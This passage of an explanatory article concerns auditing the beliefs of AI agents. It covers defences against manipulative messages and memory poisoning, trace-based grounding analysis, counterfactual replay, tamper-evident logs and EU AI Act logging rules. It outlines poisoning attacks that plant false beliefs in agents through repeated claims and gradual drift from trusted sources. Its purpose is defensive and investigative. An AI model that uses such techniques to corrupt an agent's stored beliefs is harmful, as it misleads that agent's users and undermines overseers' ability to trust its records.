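Here *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the present uncertainty about the claim and *r* is the risk that the message is manipulative, all between 0 and 1. The constant η sets the scale. When η = 1, *Q* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5, a message with no sign of pressure (*r* = 0) gives *B* = 0.4, so a proposed increase of 0.6 is reduced to 0.4. If the message is instead full of urgent demands and *r* is 0.75, the increase is reduced to 0.1.

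Under the formula, the more uncertain the agent is, the less it may change its belief, and at *u* = 1 no evidence can change it. This is odd, because one would expect a robot that knows nothing about a door to learn the most from a good reading. An engineer would have to lower *u* before applying the formula, or have the robot record its first information about the door as a new node, which goes through different checks.

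The store keeps a history of changes as well as the current values. The software uses this history to detect when many small changes have added up to more confidence than the evidence supports. An auditor could use it to work out how strong a belief was at step 4, if each change is stored with the time it was recorded.

### What Li and colleagues tested

Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested it mainly as a defence against manipulation. In one experiment, a model that accepts images and text received 1,013 deceptive requests. An automatic judge rated 67.9 per cent of its direct responses unsafe. The prototype let unsafe responses through for 8.2 per cent of the deceptive requests and wrongly blocked 2.5 per cent of 1,013 harmless cases. A simpler check, in which a language model accepted or refused each case, let unsafe responses through for only 3.7 per cent but blocked a quarter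 of the harmless cases.

Another experiment concerns stored beliefs more directly. In it, an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, went through four rounds of messages and decided whether to authorise each update. The defence then decided whether to store that update.

| Defence | Unsafe updates stored, out of 240 attacks | Harmless updates blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
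| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that judges where information came from | 20 | 10 |
| Prototype without tracing shared origins or adding up past changes | 74 | 0 |
| Full prototype | 0 | 0 |

Without those two checks, the prototype did no better than no defence, so the checks account for the whole effect. But the attacks were exactly the kinds the checks are meant to detect: repeated claims from a common origin, gradual drift in what a trusted source said, and confidence that rose beyond what the evidence supported. In an earlier test with 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, the prototype stopped every attack, but so did a plain list of trusted tools.

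Li and colleagues call their first result preliminary. They leave forged sources, corrupted registries, damaged memory and verification time for later experiments. Their experiments measured which updates the software let through, but not whether an auditor could recover an agent's earlier beliefs from the store or whether the agent's later actions depended on those beliefs.

### Inferring commitments from actions

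Most agents have no such store, and an auditor may have only a trace of their actions and the results. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) compares the evidence in the trace with what the agent's next action implies. The paper's program first divides the user's request into requirements that it can check separately. For each requirement at each step, it then checks whether the agent's next action is one that treats the requirement as settled, and whether anything in the trace so far supports that. Evidence may come from the agent's own notes and tool inputs, or from the results that tools returned.

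| Evidence in the trace | The next action treats the requirement as settled | The next action treats it as open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ungrounded | Genuine gap |
| Only the agent's own notes | Self grounded | Missed internal evidence |
| Only results from outside | Externally grounded | Missed external evidence |
| Both | Fully grounded | Missed recognition |

Suppose the requirement is that the door to room 2 is unlocked. The robot that sensed the door at step 1 and set out at step 4 is externally grounded. If the program reopens the requirement when the key turns, the robot that watched the person turn the key and went anyway is ungrounded. The method can therefore distinguish two robots whose knowledge bases are identical after step 6, as long as the trace contains what each saw.

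A language model makes the individual judgements and must cite the trace entry that supports each one. Ordinary code rejects citations to entries that don't exist or are of the wrong kind, then assigns the labels. This produces a step-by-step report, which a language model summarizes for the user.

Vineis and colleagues applied this to 548 traces of agents answering questions with the help of tools such as web search. For 32 of the traces, an annotator built the correct report by hand. The program's reports matched 82 per cent of the annotator's entries on average. When the same language model filled in the whole report in one go, it matched 6 per cent. An entry with even one wrong detail counted as an error. The program's score fell to 64 per cent on traces from an agent that the researchers had not built.

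Asking a language model to explain a trace directly is also risky. In 46 per cent of cases in the same comparison, human evaluators disagreed outright that the explanation was faithful to the trace, though they rated most of the explanations reasonably complete. Auditors can use the structured reports to decide where to look, but because nearly one entry in five is wrong, they need to check each important entry against the trace.

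### Was the recorded belief the one that drove the action?

A record can be complete and accurate even if the belief in it had no influence on what the agent did. The design of the interpreter largely removes this concern for an interpreted BDI program. The interpreter tests each plan's guard against the agent's current beliefs, as *Algorithmic debugging for BDI agents* describes for the language AgentSpeak. The tracer records changes to those same beliefs, which are the only ones the agent can act on.

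The auditor still has to check the agent's beliefs at the right point in its cycle. In each cycle, a GOAL agent processes its percepts, selects an action, and then updates its beliefs again with the action's expected result. If a message about the lock arrives just after the agent has processed its percepts, the agent cannot use it until the next cycle. An auditor reading a log ordered only by clock time could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the message.

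The auditor also has to check whether the program inspected the belief. The robot whose plan tests only for the parcel believes that the door is unlocked, but it would set out whatever it believed about the door. Koeman and colleagues display their traces as a table with a row for each kind of belief, goal and action, and a column for each step. Each cell shows whether the program inspected or changed that item at that step. If the cell for the door belief is empty at the step where the robot selects its plan, that belief played no direct part in the choice. An entry in that cell doesn't establish that the belief affected the choice, since a program can inspect a belief and then do the same thing whether or not it holds.

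This advantage disappears wherever a learned model performs part of the cycle. Agiollo and Omicini survey BDI agents that use machine learning to form beliefs, choose goals or select actions. If a neural network selects the action, the interpreter can record the network's input, but no rule shows which part of that input affected the choice.

For an agent built entirely on a language model, someone has to show that the stored belief affected what the agent did. The model's input may contain both the stored belief "the door is unlocked" and the original sensor message, and the model may act on the message without using the belief. Li and colleagues' reductions make such a mismatch more likely. The software may raise the strength of a belief by only 0.1 because a message is suspiciously urgent, but if the message remains in the model's input, the model can still act as if it had not been discounted.

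The method of Vineis and colleagues does not establish the link either. It infers the commitment from the next action, so the two are guaranteed to match. A robot that sets out without considering the door would count as treating the door as unlocked.

A more direct test is to change the belief and see whether the action changes. *A Survey on AgentOps* describes the procedure: load the trace of a failed run, alter one element of the agent's state at a checkpoint, and let the agent continue from there. For the robot, it could go like this:

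1. Load the state from just before step 4 and let the agent continue 100 times without any change. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single run proves little.
2. Change "the door is unlocked" to "the door is locked" in the store, and let the agent continue another 100 times.
3. Compare how often the robot sets out.

If the robot sets out 95 times without the change and 5 times with it, the stored belief strongly affects whether it sets out in that state. If it sets out 95 times in both cases, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may not use the store, or it may have detected that the changed store contradicts the sensor message and relied on the message. Changing the message and the store separately, and then together, would help to distinguish these. The test also needs the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn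 by the time of the audit. Even with that version, the test shows how the agent tends to behave in that state, but doesn't establish what happened in the run under audit.

An engineer can avoid some of this work by adding a rule that checks the model's proposed action before it runs. The rule might allow go(2) only if the store contains "the door is unlocked" with enough strength. In Li and colleagues' test with tools, the software similarly checked whether trusted sources supported the agent's choice of tool before letting it proceed. An auditor can then reliably tell from the record why the software allowed the action, but not why the model proposed it.

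### Missing entries

Every method of this kind depends on what the software recorded. Vineis and colleagues state that their program can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the trace. A gap in the log can produce a wrong label. If the software failed to save the sensor reading from step 1, the robot's trip would appear ungrounded, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the robot had left without any evidence about the door.

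Recording beliefs without slowing the agents can leave gaps in the record. Koeman and colleagues put new entries in a queue, and a separate low-priority process writes them to a file. If the computer fails, the entries still in the queue, which describe the last moments before the failure, may be lost. An engineer could make the agent wait before a risky action until the entries recording what led to it are in the file, so that only risky actions are delayed.

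Numbering the entries lets an auditor notice when one has disappeared. It does not reveal events that the software never tried to record, such as the model reading a note from its memory. Replaying the changes from one checkpoint to the next can reveal such an event only if it altered the stored state.

### Later alterations

Someone may also change a log after the event. For example, an operator could edit the reading at step 1 from "unlocked" to "locked", which would make the robot appear to have ignored a clear warning. A sound system adds a correction as a new entry with its own record time instead of changing the original entry.

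A common protection is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the operator edits the reading at step 1, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The operator could recompute all the later hashes, so the agent should regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the operator's control. The auditor can then detect any change to the entries before that hash.

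The chain protects entries only after the outsider receives the hash. It cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If a language model misread a message, for example, its entry would be wrong but the chain would still be intact.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a parcel robot might not be one.

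These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 12 requires logs of events but does not mention beliefs. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This is close to a record of the evidence behind a conclusion. For other high-risk systems, a provider could arguably comply by logging incoming events and the agent's actions. An auditor could not reliably use such a log to reconstruct the beliefs of an agent that makes random choices. Article 12 itself also does not require providers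 to make later changes to the log detectable, although Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity.
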